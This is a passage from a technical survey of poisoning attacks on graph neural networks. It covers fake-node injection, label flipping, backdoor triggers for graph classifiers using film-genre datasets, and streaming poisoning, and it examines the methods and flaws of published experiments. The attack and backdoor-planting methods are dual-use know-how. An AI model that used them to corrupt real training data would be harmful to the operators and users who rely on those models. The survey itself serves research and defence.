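where $f_{ic}$ is the network's score for node $i$ and class $c$, and $y_i$ is the correct class. The budget limits the total number of nonzero entries in $B$, $C$ and $X_{\text{fake}}$. As printed, $J$ has a zero gradient for any node that the network still classifies correctly, so a working version presumably takes the maximum over the wrong classes only.

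The fake nodes start without features or links to other nodes. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of $J$ for every missing link and feature, then adds the link and the feature with the largest values. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the attacker designs the fake nodes to fool a trained network and ignores their effect on training. A variant called Greedy-GAN adds a second network that classifies features as real or fake, and the attacker also tries to fool that network.

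In the main test, Wang and colleagues attacked 100 random nodes by adding fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph's original nodes, with ten links each on average. On Cora, this means about 68 nodes and 680 links, an eighth of the original link count. They then retrained the network on the altered graph for 50 passes, since operators commonly retrain at intervals. The table shows the percentage of target nodes that a standard graph convolutional network classified correctly. Nettack, included for comparison, edits the links and features of existing nodes.

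| | Cora | Citeseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean graph | 81 | 73 |
| Random fake nodes, no retraining | 79 | 69 |
| Greedy attack, no retraining | 3 | 4 |
| Greedy attack, after retraining | 4 | 8 |
| Greedy-GAN, no retraining | 9 | 3 |
| Greedy-GAN, after retraining | 11 | 3 |
| Nettack, after retraining | 4 | 7 |

Retraining the network undid almost none of the damage. This doesn't prove the fake nodes corrupted the weights, because they were still in the graph when the retrained network made its predictions and would distort the targets' vectors under any weights. Removing the fake nodes after retraining and testing again would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

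The attack was less effective against well-connected nodes. In one run on Citeseer, accuracy after retraining fell from 78% to 2.5% among nodes with up to five links, but stayed at 100% among nodes with more than twenty. Attacking the whole test set also took far more effort. On Cora, with 5% fake nodes and 10,000 added links, nearly twice as many as in the original graph, accuracy fell to 15% without retraining. Even random fake nodes with the same number of links lowered it to 42%.

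### NIPA: learning where to attach fake nodes

Sun and colleagues developed an attack that accounts for the victim model's training. Their method, NIPA (node injection poisoning attack), is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It adds fake nodes to the training set and also chooses their labels. NIPA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions lead to higher rewards.

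The state consists of the current poisoned graph and the current labels of the fake nodes. Neural networks compress both into vectors that the agent can use.

In each action, the agent picks a fake node, any other node to link it to, and a label for the fake node. It makes these choices one at a time, which keeps the search manageable. With 28 fake nodes on Cora-ML, there are 28 × 2,838 × 7, or about 556,000, combinations of fake node, linked node and label, but the agent only has to score 28 + 2,838 + 7 = 2,873 options.

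To compute the reward, the attacker trains a stand-in classifier on the current graph and measures its error rate. The reward is +1 if the new link and label raised the error rate and −1 if they did not. Sun and colleagues chose this coarse signal because a single link barely changes accuracy. But the attacker gets the same reward for a link that causes one error as for one that causes ten.

The agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, which should satisfy

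$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma=0.9$ makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards still count, an action can have a high value if it prepares for later ones, and a greedy search would miss this. Three networks estimate the values of the three parts of the action. The attack stops when the agent has used up its link budget, and the victim then trains on the poisoned graph.

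NIPA gives the fake nodes the average features of the real nodes plus random noise, and does not optimise these features. The link budget gives a fake node as many links as an average real one. On Cora-ML, 1% fake nodes means 28 nodes and about 160 links. A graph convolutional network scored 85.4% on the clean graph and the following percentages after training on poisoned graphs.

| Fake nodes added | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
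| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random links and labels | 84.0 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| NIPA with random labels | 80.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| NIPA | 79.0 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 69.8 |

The 10% budget added 281 fake nodes to the roughly 281 real ones the victim trained on, so half of its training set was fake. Random injection alone accounts for about ten of the sixteen points lost at this budget. Choosing the labels added only one or two points to the drop, with standard deviations of two to four points over five runs. Choosing the links matters more, and it already helps the attack at a 1% budget.

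### Fake nodes that someone else labels

NIPA assumes that the attacker chooses each fake account's training label, but often the operator's staff or an automatic process assigns it. Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023) designed an attack called NICKI for this situation in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*. The attacker tries to make the model classify members of a target class, such as fraudulent accounts, as members of a base class, such as legitimate ones.

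The attack first makes the fake nodes resemble the base class. It links them to members of that class, favoring members with many links, and uses a generative model to give them typical features, so that an annotator would probably label them as members. It then adds more links and adjusts the features to bring the nodes' vectors close to those of the target class. A victim model that trains on these nodes learns to assign that region of the vector space to the base class, so it misclassifies real target nodes as base class members.

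The disguise removes most of the attack's effect. On Cora, the victim model classified 81.9% of the target class correctly before the attack. With fake nodes equal to 15% of the target class, accuracy fell to 39.8% without the disguise but only to 72.1% with it. On Citeseer, the disguised attack lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 73.2%. That difference means little, because Sharma and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, and some random injections on Citeseer raised accuracy by a point or more. The undisguised figures apply to an attacker who can get fake nodes into the training set without having to deceive anyone, an assumption NICKI was designed to avoid.

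*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* describes a newer injection attack that also uses reinforcement learning, but it is an evasion attack. The attacker queries a fully trained victim while designing one fake node with one link for each target. On Cora, the attack raised a graph convolutional network's misclassification rate from 19.8% to 63.8%. The result does not show what would happen if the operator trained on the fake nodes.

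### How a false label spreads

A label-flipping attack changes only the training labels, not the graph or the node features. One wrong label can affect many nodes because a GNN represents each node partly by its neighbours' features. Training then associates the features of the whole neighbourhood with the wrong class, so the model can also misclassify unlabelled nodes with similar neighbourhoods.

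Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, worked with a simplified model in which one can calculate this spread exactly. They took the linear network that Metattack uses as its surrogate, with combined features $\hat X=\bar A^2X$, and fitted it by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Its scores for the unlabelled nodes are

$$\hat Y_u=QH,\qquad Q=\hat X_u\left(\hat X_l^\top\hat X_l+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\hat X_l^\top.$$

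The subscripts $l$ and $u$ select the labelled and unlabelled nodes. $H$ has one row per labelled node, with a 1 in the column of its possibly false label. The entry $Q_{ij}$ is the influence of labelled node $j$ on unlabelled node $i$, and it depends only on the graph and the features. If the attacker changes $j$'s label from class $p$ to class $q$, then for every unlabelled node $i$, an amount $Q_{ij}$ of its score moves from $p$ to $q$. The effects of several flips add up, so a standard solver can find the set of flips that takes the most score away from the correct classes without searching through retrained models.

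Testing every possible single label flip on a real GNN is feasible when the graph is very small. Lingam and colleagues did this on a 93-node, three-class piece of Cora-ML, with 19 labelled nodes for training. The worst flip lowered accuracy from 81% to 64%, averaged over ten data splits.

### Attacks that looked stronger than they were

*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022) computes the attack using label propagation instead of the neural network. Label propagation is an older method in which labels spread from labelled nodes to similar unlabelled ones. In one version, the similarity of two nodes is $\exp(-\gamma\|x_i-x_j\|^2)$, which depends only on their features. The attacker computes how strongly each known label affects the propagation error, selects the labels with the largest gradients, and changes them all to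 the class with the highest number.

In experiments, the attack did about as much harm as LafAK, a 2020 attack that approximates the whole GNN. The version without access to the graph worked about as well as the others, and the same false labels harmed several kinds of GNN, so an attacker would not need to know the links or the victim's architecture.

Lingam and colleagues re-examined this attack and two earlier ones and found that the published tests had not simulated a competent defender. The attacked models used default settings, such as learning rates, that suited clean data. Trying just 20 configurations recovered much of the lost accuracy. The training sets also contained the same number of nodes from each class, although two or three classes dominate these datasets. Drawing the labelled nodes at random changed the results by up to 17 points. The earlier studies had neither tried models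 designed to resist false labels nor reported how much results varied between splits.

One error that favoured the victim was leaving the validation labels clean. These labels guide tuning and decide when training stops, so they kept the victim from fitting the false labels too closely. Poisoning them as well made every attack stronger. The clean validation set was also implausibly large. On Cora-ML it had 500 nodes, against 140 for training, and a defender with 500 trustworthy labels would train on them.

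Lingam and colleagues instead let the attacker poison all the labels the defender has. They divide these labels equally between training and validation, tune the victim and average over ten splits. With these corrections, LafAK did about nine points less damage on Cora-ML on average across models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023), their earlier workshop paper, reported a largest difference of 19.37% on that dataset. Against a tuned victim on Cora-ML, the attack by Liu and colleagues did no better than random flips when it changed 5% or 15% of the labels. It did better than random flips on CoraFull, a citation graph with 70 classes, where changing 15% of the labels left accuracy at 47.6%, compared with 54.7% for random flips.

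Lingam and colleagues also found stronger attacks, so the corrected tests do not show that GNNs resist false labels. The strongest on average uses the linear model above and flips labels between only two classes. On a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, flipping 5% of the training labels this way left accuracy at 48.2%, compared with 66.9% for random flips. Attacks that unrolled the victim's training were weaker on average, unlike with edges.

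An attacker can do better with fewer options, partly because scattered errors split their effect among several wrong classes. Suppose 30% of the labels in one of seven classes are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong class gets 5% of the labels against 70% for the right one, but if they all go to one class, that class gets 30%. Lingam and colleagues proved that random flips do the most harm when they all use a single wrong class. The less restricted attacks also tended to overfit the surrogate, and they lost strength against the tuned victim.

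Their main experiments give the attacker the true labels of the test nodes, but replacing those labels with a model's predictions made almost no difference to the strongest attack. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) instead offers proofs that no set of label flips within a given budget can change a prediction.

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) reports figures for a graph convolutional network without defences. It uses an attack from Lingam and colleagues that replaces the linear model with a formula for an infinitely wide GNN.

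| Training labels flipped | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | 82.7 | 76.8 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Citeseer | 74.1 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 36.8 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 79.4 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 48.2 | 35.2 |

The same attack did less on Actor, a network whose links record which actors occur together and whose neighbours often have different labels. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 29.4% to 27.3%. A related attack that uses more than two classes lowered it to 20.0%, so false labels can do harm even where a node's neighbours are of little use for predicting its label. But a classifier that starts at 29.4% accuracy is a poor basis for conclusions about film data in general.

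### Edges, nodes and labels compared

Researchers have tested all three kinds of poisoning against a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML and Citeseer. The table compares results on Cora-ML, and its first row comes from the 2019 Metattack experiments.

| Attacker changes | Access needed | Budget | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links | Control over other people's links | 399 links | 83.4 → 75.5 |
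| Fake nodes (Sun and colleagues) | New accounts, accepted links, a say over their labels | 28 nodes, about 160 links | 85.4 → 79.0 |
| Fake nodes (Sun and colleagues) | As above | 281 nodes, about 1,600 links | 85.4 → 69.8 |
| Labels (Bissessur and colleagues) | Control over the labels of chosen training nodes | About 14 labels | 82.7 → 76.8 |
| Labels (Bissessur and colleagues) | As above | 28 labels | 82.7 → 64.7 |

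Changing labels does the most harm per item changed, which is plausible because the victim learns from fewer than 300 labels but nearly 8,000 links. However, the attacker must be able to falsify the labels that matter most. A contributor who labels whatever items the platform assigns would do about as much damage as someone flipping labels closer to random. Fake nodes require the least access, unless the attacker also needs to control their labels. NICKI's results suggest that losing that control can weaken the attack considerably.

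The table supports only this rough ordering, because the experiments used different data splits and attackers with different knowledge, and because a fake node adds links, features and a label at once. The 2018 attack's single-digit accuracies aren't comparable with these figures because they cover 100 chosen nodes, and neither are NICKI's, which cover a single class. The same percentage can also mean different budgets. On Cora-ML, 5% of the training labels was seven labels for Lingam and colleagues and about fourteen for Bissessur and colleagues.

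## Poisoning a classifier of whole graphs, with movie genres as the example

A genre classifier trains on a thousand or more separate ego-networks and then predicts the genre of a new one. For a poisoned training collection $\mathcal D'$ and a set $\mathcal T$ of clean test graphs, the attacker's two-level problem becomes

$$\max_{\mathcal D'}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{(G,y)\in\mathcal T}\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G),y\right)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal D'|}\sum_{(G',y')\in\mathcal D'}\ell\left(f_\theta(G'),y'\right),$$

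with $\mathcal D'$ limited by the budget. All the damage comes through $\theta^*$.

### Which graphs to change, and how much

The attacker first has to choose which graphs to change, and there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to pick ten of the 1,000 graphs in IMDB-BINARY. Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks*, point out that poisoners can heavily alter the training graphs they choose, as long as those graphs make up a small part of the data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who can change several training graphs at once, with a different combination of changes to edges, nodes and features in each. Such an attacker can replace a graph completely.

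A heavily altered graph still counts only once in the training loss, which is an average over graphs. But some graphs pull harder on the parameters than others. If the last layer scores class $c$ as $w_c^\top h_G$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$ with a softmax, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss for one graph is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_c}=\left(p_c-\mathbb 1[c=y]\right)h_G.$$

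The bracket can't exceed 1 in size, but $h_G$ can be long. With a sum readout, the $h_G$ of a false graph of 60 people is about three times as long as that of a 20-person graph with similar node vectors, so it pulls about three times as hard. A mean readout removes this advantage. An attacker might therefore do better with a few very large graphs if the model uses a sum readout, but this follows only from the formula, which doesn't account for how easily an operator would notice such graphs.

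### Illustration: one false credit, several changed graphs

The film graphs overlap because each person appears in the ego-networks of all their colleagues. The following example is a calculation, not an experiment.

A film has a cast of five, and someone falsely adds a sixth actor, $a$, who has never worked with any of them. The five already share links with one another through this film, so the false credit adds five links to the collaboration network, one from $a$ to each. In the training collection the effects are larger:

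| Ego-network of | New people | New links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 5 | 15 (5 to $a$, 10 among the others) |
| Each of the five cast members | 1 | 5 (from $a$ to all five) |

Six training graphs change, and together they gain 40 links. For a cast of $m$, the false credit adds $m$ links to the network, changes $m+1$ ego-networks and adds $m(3m+1)/2$ links to them in total. A cast of ten changes 11 graphs and adds 155 links to them. These are minimum figures, because anyone who has worked with both $a$ and a cast member also gets a new link in their own ego-network, and $a$'s new colleagues may already have worked with some of the old ones.

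This attack can be measured as one false record, five false links or six altered graphs (0.6% of IMDB-BINARY). The count of six graphs holds only if all six ego-networks are in the training set, and only within the network of the film's own genre.

It's much less clear whether the false credit would do any harm. All six graphs keep their correct labels and become somewhat larger and denser, which might shift the boundary between Action and Romance slightly, or not at all. An attacker who edits the dataset files directly could choose each graph and each change separately, but someone who can only submit film records has to accept every change a record causes.

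### Illustration: identical graphs with different genres

A model that gets only structure must give identical graphs identical predictions. Say that a certain shape occurs 20 times in the training data, 12 times with the label Action and 8 times with the label Romance. If the model gives this shape the Action probability $p$, its training loss on the 20 copies is

$$-12\log p-8\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=12/20=0.60$. The model predicts Action. Now an attacker adds five more copies with the label Romance. The best-fitting probability falls to $12/25=0.48$, and the prediction for every graph of this shape flips to Romance. Four copies would only produce a tie. An attacker who can change existing labels needs just three, which gives $9/20=0.45$.

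An attacker could produce the extra copies with few fake film records. The ego-network of someone who has appeared in only one film consists of that film's cast, with every pair linked. If the shape is 12 people who are all linked, one invented romance with a cast of 12 newcomers adds 12 copies of it, all labelled Romance.

However, flipping one shape does little damage. If 60% of new graphs of this shape are still Action films, accuracy on them drops from 60% to 40%. In a dataset of 1,000 graphs, the shape's 20 copies make up 2% of the data, so the five added graphs lower overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Flipping any other shape also causes less than one extra error per added graph. If $a$ copies of a shape carry the majority label and $r$ carry the other, the flip takes $a-r+1$ added graphs and causes $a-r$ extra errors in a test set as large as the training set. A shape with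 nearly balanced labels takes few added graphs to flip, but the flip causes few extra errors because the model was already wrong on almost half of the copies. Lowering accuracy by five points would take more than 50 added graphs, or more than 25 changed labels. To do more damage per graph, an attack has to change predictions for graphs that it never copied. This limit matters less to an attacker who wants one particular shape misclassified.

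The film data offer many opportunities for such flips. The counts given by Ivanov and colleagues imply that the 318 graphs in IMDB-BINARY with a differently labelled copy share about 45 shapes, roughly seven copies per shape. In IMDB-MULTI, 1,120 such graphs share about 67 shapes, an average of 17 copies each, so the example of 20 is plausible. About 6.4% of all pairs of graphs in IMDB-MULTI are identical, so at least one shape must occur 120 times or more. Ivanov and colleagues attribute many duplicates to the graphs' small size and to how the data arose, including from actors' ego-networks.

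A real network shares its parameters across shapes and can't fit each one separately, so its probability for this shape may not be close to 0.60. An experiment by Ivanov and colleagues suggests the simple picture is still useful. GIN trained on IMDB-BINARY was 73.3% accurate on test graphs with an identical copy in the training set. Replacing its answers on these graphs with the training copies' labels gave an accuracy of 73.1%. On IMDB-MULTI the two figures were 48.8% and 48.6%. The network was about as accurate as looking up the label, although the two may not have given the same answer each time.

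Ivanov and colleagues also published cleaned versions of the datasets. They kept one graph per shape and dropped every shape with conflicting labels, which left 493 graphs in IMDB-BINARY and 321 in IMDB-MULTI. Poisoning experiments on both the original and cleaned datasets would show how much of an attack's effect comes from duplicates.

### A reinforcement-learning attack on synthetic shapes

Dineen and colleagues wanted an agent that learns which training graphs are worth poisoning. They used a toy dataset of eight kinds of graph, including stars, wheels, grids and complete graphs, with 150 graphs for training and 30 for testing, though their plot captions give 180 training graphs. The victim was a graph convolutional network with two layers and a mean readout, and each node's only feature was its number of incoming links. They trained the network on the clean data for 70 passes.

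The attack then runs in episodes of ten insertions. At each step:

1. The agent receives a summary of every training graph, consisting of means, maxima and minima.
2. It picks one training graph. This is its only choice.
3. The program inserts a random subgraph of ten nodes into that graph, linking each pair of the ten with probability 0.75. The graph keeps its label.
4. The victim continues training from its existing parameters for one more pass over the changed data.
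5. The agent receives a reward equal to the drop in the victim's test accuracy.

The agent learns with REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more probable if high rewards followed them. Dineen and colleagues ran 175 episodes, repeated the experiment ten times and compared the agent with one that picks graphs at random.

The paper reports that the trained agent made a "modest improvement over random search" and had fewer episodes in which the poisoning accidentally raised accuracy. It also uses a linear regression to see which choices went with larger drops in accuracy, and star graphs appeared most often among the ten largest coefficients.

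The reward is the main weakness of this experiment as a model of a real attack. The agent needs the victim's accuracy on the test set after every insertion, 1,750 times in each run, and few outsiders could get that. It also learns from the same 30 graphs that are used to measure its success. Each graph accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the agent may partly have learned to make the victim misclassify those particular graphs. A second test set that the agent never saw would have shown whether it did. Dineen and colleagues add that they kept the victim's settings fixed and that a well-tuned network might resist the attack better.

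In a second experiment, Dineen and colleagues made the graphs about ten times as large, with 1,500 to 2,000 nodes. The clean model became more accurate and the attack did much less damage, although the trained agent kept some advantage over random choice. They conclude that larger graphs let the network draw clearer boundaries between classes. But they kept the inserted subgraph at ten nodes, less than 1% of a 1,500-node graph, and a mean readout dilutes its effect accordingly. The attack may have done less damage only because it changed a smaller share of each graph.

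They did not run the attack on film data. Ten extra people would enlarge an average IMDB-BINARY graph by half, so film graphs could be easy to disturb. But the toy classes have exact definitions, whereas a genre classifier already makes errors that could easily hide a modest effect.

### Random subgraphs as triggers

Backdoors have received much more attention than attacks on overall accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on graph classifiers that needs no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of the victim model. The attacker generates a random subgraph as the trigger and selects some training graphs. In each one, the attacker picks as many random nodes as the trigger has, replaces the links among them with the trigger's links and sets the label to the target class. Later the attacker inserts the trigger into a test graph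 in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an operator who crowdsources training graphs from users, some of whom are malicious.

They tested the attack on ego-networks from Bitcoin transactions and Twitter accounts, and on COLLAB, a set of researchers' collaboration networks labeled with one of three fields of physics. COLLAB closely resembles the film data, since its graphs are ego-networks of people who worked together, about half of all pairs are linked, and the only node feature in these experiments is the degree. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs with a trigger that had a fifth as many nodes as an average graph and about 80% of its pairs linked. The table shows how often GIN assigned the target label to test graphs from other classes.

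| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Poisoned model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Clean model, trigger in test graph | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Poisoned model, trigger in test graph | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The last row gives the usual success rate, which overstates what the model learned from the poison. On COLLAB, a model that has never trained on the trigger still assigns the target label to 52% of test graphs with the trigger added. Adding the trigger makes a graph harder to classify, and the model's wrong answers favour the target class, which has the most training graphs. Poisoning raises the rate by another 23 points on COLLAB, 27 on Bitcoin and 58 on Twitter. Accuracy on clean graphs falls by only two or three points.

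The exact pattern of the trigger hardly matters. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random subgraph for every poisoned graph on Twitter, the attack's success rate was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed subgraph. The model seems to learn a general kind of structure, such as a randomly wired dense patch. Triggers from two other generators, which produce more natural-looking networks, were less effective, presumably because they stand out less. Placing the trigger on nodes that were already densely linked to each other, instead of on random nodes, reduced the success rate from 82% to 28% on Twitter but made almost no difference on COLLAB.

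Zhang and colleagues also tested how the density of the clean graphs affects the attack, by deleting random links from the Twitter graphs and using a trigger with a density of 0.3. The attack generally worked better on sparser graphs, but it did worse when the graphs' density matched the trigger's than when it was slightly higher or lower.

These findings suggest that small triggers would work poorly on film graphs. A trigger a fifth the size of an average IMDB-BINARY graph has four people, and at a density of 0.8 nearly every pair of them is linked. Any film with four cast members creates a fully linked group of four, so clean film graphs contain many similar patterns. An attacker would need a larger or more unusual trigger.

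### Triggers designed for each graph

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the random trigger with one that a neural network designs for each graph. In this attack, called GTA, the attacker publishes a pre-trained GNN containing the backdoor, and the victim adds a classifier to it and continues training on clean data. GTA doesn't poison the victim's training data, but its trigger design is still relevant because later papers use GTA as a baseline for poisoning attacks.

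The attacker doesn't know the victim's final classifier, so GTA works on the vector $h_G$ that the GNN computes for each graph. It alternates between bringing the vectors of graphs with the trigger close to those of the target class and keeping the vectors of clean graphs where they were. A generator network takes the part of the graph that the trigger will replace and produces new links and node features for it. To keep the change small, the attack replaces the part that is already most similar to the trigger.

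Xi and colleagues report that their attack, GTA, succeeds at least 91.4% of the time in graph classification. In one test, they pre-trained a model on a set of molecules, Toxicant, and the victim continued training it on another, AIDS. The attacker had access to 1% of the AIDS dataset. GTA succeeded on 98.0% of graphs, against 89.4% for a fixed trigger whose nodes are all linked to each other. With the datasets swapped, the rates were 99.8% and 80.2%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points in these two cases.

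GTA can change both links and atom features in molecule graphs, but only links in film graphs. It is uncertain how much tailoring the trigger helps in general. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that a later comparison found GTA about as effective as random triggers. But *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) found that optimised triggers did much better than random ones on COLLAB. It studied a setting where several parties, some of them malicious, train one model together without pooling their data. In one comparison with four-node triggers, optimised triggers succeeded 84% of the time and random ones 54%. Four nodes is a small part of a graph of 74 people, so optimising the trigger may help most when it has to be small.

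### Correct labels and several triggers at once

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can give a poisoned graph any label. An attacker who can alter graphs but not labels has to use a "clean-label" attack, which means putting the trigger into graphs that already belong to the target class and hoping that the model learns to rely on it.

*A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports a success rate of 97.8% on the AIDS molecules with 1% of the data poisoned. Raising the share to 7% added only one percentage point. Across five datasets, the loss of accuracy on clean data varied by less than half a percentage point as the poisoned share grew.

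Results elsewhere are less favourable to the attacker. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* adapted older attacks to node classification on PubMed, with the poisoned nodes keeping their correct labels. With 100 poisoned nodes, random triggers succeeded 22% of the time, GTA 38% and the best older method 71%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes barely helped. The paper attributes this to correctly labelled examples already containing good evidence for their class, so the model learns to rely little on the trigger. Its own attack trains the triggers to outweigh this evidence, and also beat earlier clean-label attacks on three collections of molecules and proteins.

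That explanation leaves open whether the attack would work on a film classifier. Structure is weak evidence of genre, so a consistent trigger in Romance graphs might be the most useful pattern available to the model. But the trigger also worked on AIDS, at the other extreme, where the network in Ivanov and colleagues' tests classified 99.6% of the graphs correctly. Nearly all the clean-label evidence comes from data with informative node features, so it is still unknown whether a trigger made only of links would work in a small, dense film graph.

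An attacker might also want several triggers, such as one for each genre in IMDB-MULTI. *BadImplant* (2026) tested whether the older method of replacing part of a graph can plant several backdoors at once. On graphs made from CIFAR-10 images, every trigger worked more than 99% of the time. On Reddit discussion graphs, where the model receives only the graph structure, three triggers worked 58%, 87% and 57% of the time. *BadImplant* attributes the lower rates to interference, in which a dominant trigger makes the others harder to learn. Its own method, which injects triggers instead of replacing existing structure, did better. A film graph of 13 people has far less room for three distinct patterns than the Reddit graphs, which average almost 400 nodes.

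### Direct evidence on film graphs

Downer and colleagues come closest to a poisoning experiment on the film collections. They planted several kinds of backdoor in six datasets, including IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI, and trained three types of GNN on them. Most triggers in the other four datasets had 2 to 12 nodes, but the film datasets required triggers of 26 to 36 nodes. Downer and colleagues attribute this to the large number of links per person. The result fits the expectation that small triggers don't stand out in film graphs.

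It also makes the attack very conspicuous, because most of these triggers are larger than the graphs they are meant to be inserted into. In the original attack by Zhang and colleagues, a trigger that doesn't fit replaces the whole graph. If the same happened here, many of the poisoned film graphs were just random networks with a false label. Downer and colleagues also poisoned 20% of the training data, four times the share that Zhang and colleagues used, to have enough examples to detect.

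Their work aimed to detect poisoned training graphs, so their main results measure how well a defender can pick them out. These results don't show whether a trigger works, because effective and ineffective triggers can both be easy or hard to find. For an attack with triggers of only three or four nodes, they report detection results on the other four datasets but not on the film data.

Other recent work is related but doesn't answer the question. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) uses a dataset named IMDB, but that dataset is a heterogeneous graph, with nodes of several types, rather than a collection of ego-networks. Averaged over this and two other datasets, a random trigger succeeded 35% of the time with a 1% budget and 82% with a 3% budget. *SA²GFM* (2025) tests graph classifiers that learn from five examples per class under three strengths of targeted poisoning, and finds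 its own method more robust than the alternatives. With so few examples, one bad graph is a large share of the training data, so those results are weak evidence about a collection of a thousand graphs.

The evidence on film graphs is therefore very thin. There are test-time attacks on IMDB-MULTI, but no published study seems to measure how much a given number of false graphs, links or labels lowers a genre classifier's accuracy on either film collection. The COLLAB results are probably the best guide to backdoors, though its graphs are several times larger and its labels more predictable. Among three classes, GIN correctly classified 78% of clean COLLAB graphs but only 52% of IMDB-MULTI graphs. Anyone testing a backdoor on the film data would also have to report how often a clean model gives the target label. GIN is wrong on about a quarter of IMDB-BINARY graphs, so an attacker who wants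 Action graphs classified as Romance may succeed about 25% of the time without poisoning the model.

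## Poisoning a model that learns from a stream

When a model learns from a stream, one false item affects every later update, and the harm it does depends on when it arrives. An attacker can also watch how the model responds and adapt the next item. The experiments on such attacks use models without graphs, such as linear classifiers, clustering methods and image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about GNNs.

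### Illustration: recovering from ten false items

In the earlier example, a graph shape has 12 Action copies and 8 Romance copies, and the model gives it an Action probability of 0.60. An attacker injects ten more copies labeled Romance, and then clean copies arrive again, 60% of them labeled Action. The following calculation assumes a very simple model that stores one probability $p$ for the shape.

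With a fixed step of 0.05, each new copy moves the probability a twentieth of the way towards its own label:

$$p_t=0.95\,p_{t-1}+0.05\,z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is 1 for Action and 0 for Romance. Ten Romance copies lower $p$ to $0.60\times0.95^{10}\approx0.36$. After $n$ clean copies it has risen, on average, to $0.60-0.24\times0.95^n$.

A model that uses a running mean sets $p$ to the share of Action among all copies so far. The attack lowers this share to $12/30=0.40$, and $n$ clean copies then raise it to $0.60-6/(30+n)$ on average.

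| | Fixed step of 0.05 | Running mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After ten false items | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Clean items until $p$ exceeds 0.5 | 18 | 31 |
| Clean items until $p$ exceeds 0.59 | 63 | 571 |

The fixed step does worse at first but recovers much sooner, because old items lose 5% of their weight with every new one, whereas the running mean always gives a false item the same weight as any other. A longer history favors the running mean. If the shape had appeared 200 times before the attack, the running mean would fall only to 0.57, while the fixed-step model would still fall to 0.36. Even without an attack, forgetting makes the fixed-step probability fluctuate around 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it sometimes drops below 0.5 by chance.

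The running mean is also an online update, with a step of $1/t$ for the $t$-th item, so the two models differ only in their learning rates. The learning rate determines which positions in the stream are worth attacking. With the fixed step, the newest item has a weight of 0.05 and one from 50 items earlier has a weight of about 0.004, so an attacker who cares about the final model should attack late. An attacker who wants wrong answers throughout the stream should attack earlier, because an early item has more time to do harm.

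### Choosing items when the whole stream is known

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings in which the attacker has different goals. In the semi-online setting, the operator trains on a stream but uses only the final weights $w_T$, so the attacker maximises the harm $f(w_T)$. In the fully online setting, the operator uses the model throughout the stream, so the attacker maximises the total harm $\sum_t f(w_t)$. In both, the attacker may change at most $K$ of the $T$ items.

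The victim is a linear classifier for two classes, trained by online gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\left[\nabla\ell\left(w_t,(x_t,y_t)\right)+\lambda w_t\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss, and the term $\lambda w_t$ keeps the weights small. The attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the whole stream, including items that have not arrived yet. The victim forces every feature into the range from −1 to 1, so the attacker can't succeed with a single item that has very large feature values.

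In Metattack, the attacker differentiates through the training of a surrogate, which may differ from the victim's. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows every update the victim will make and can differentiate through the real ones. For an item $x_i$ and some later weights $w_t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f(w_t)}{\partial x_i}=\nabla f(w_t)^\top J_{t-1}\,J_{t-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\,\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

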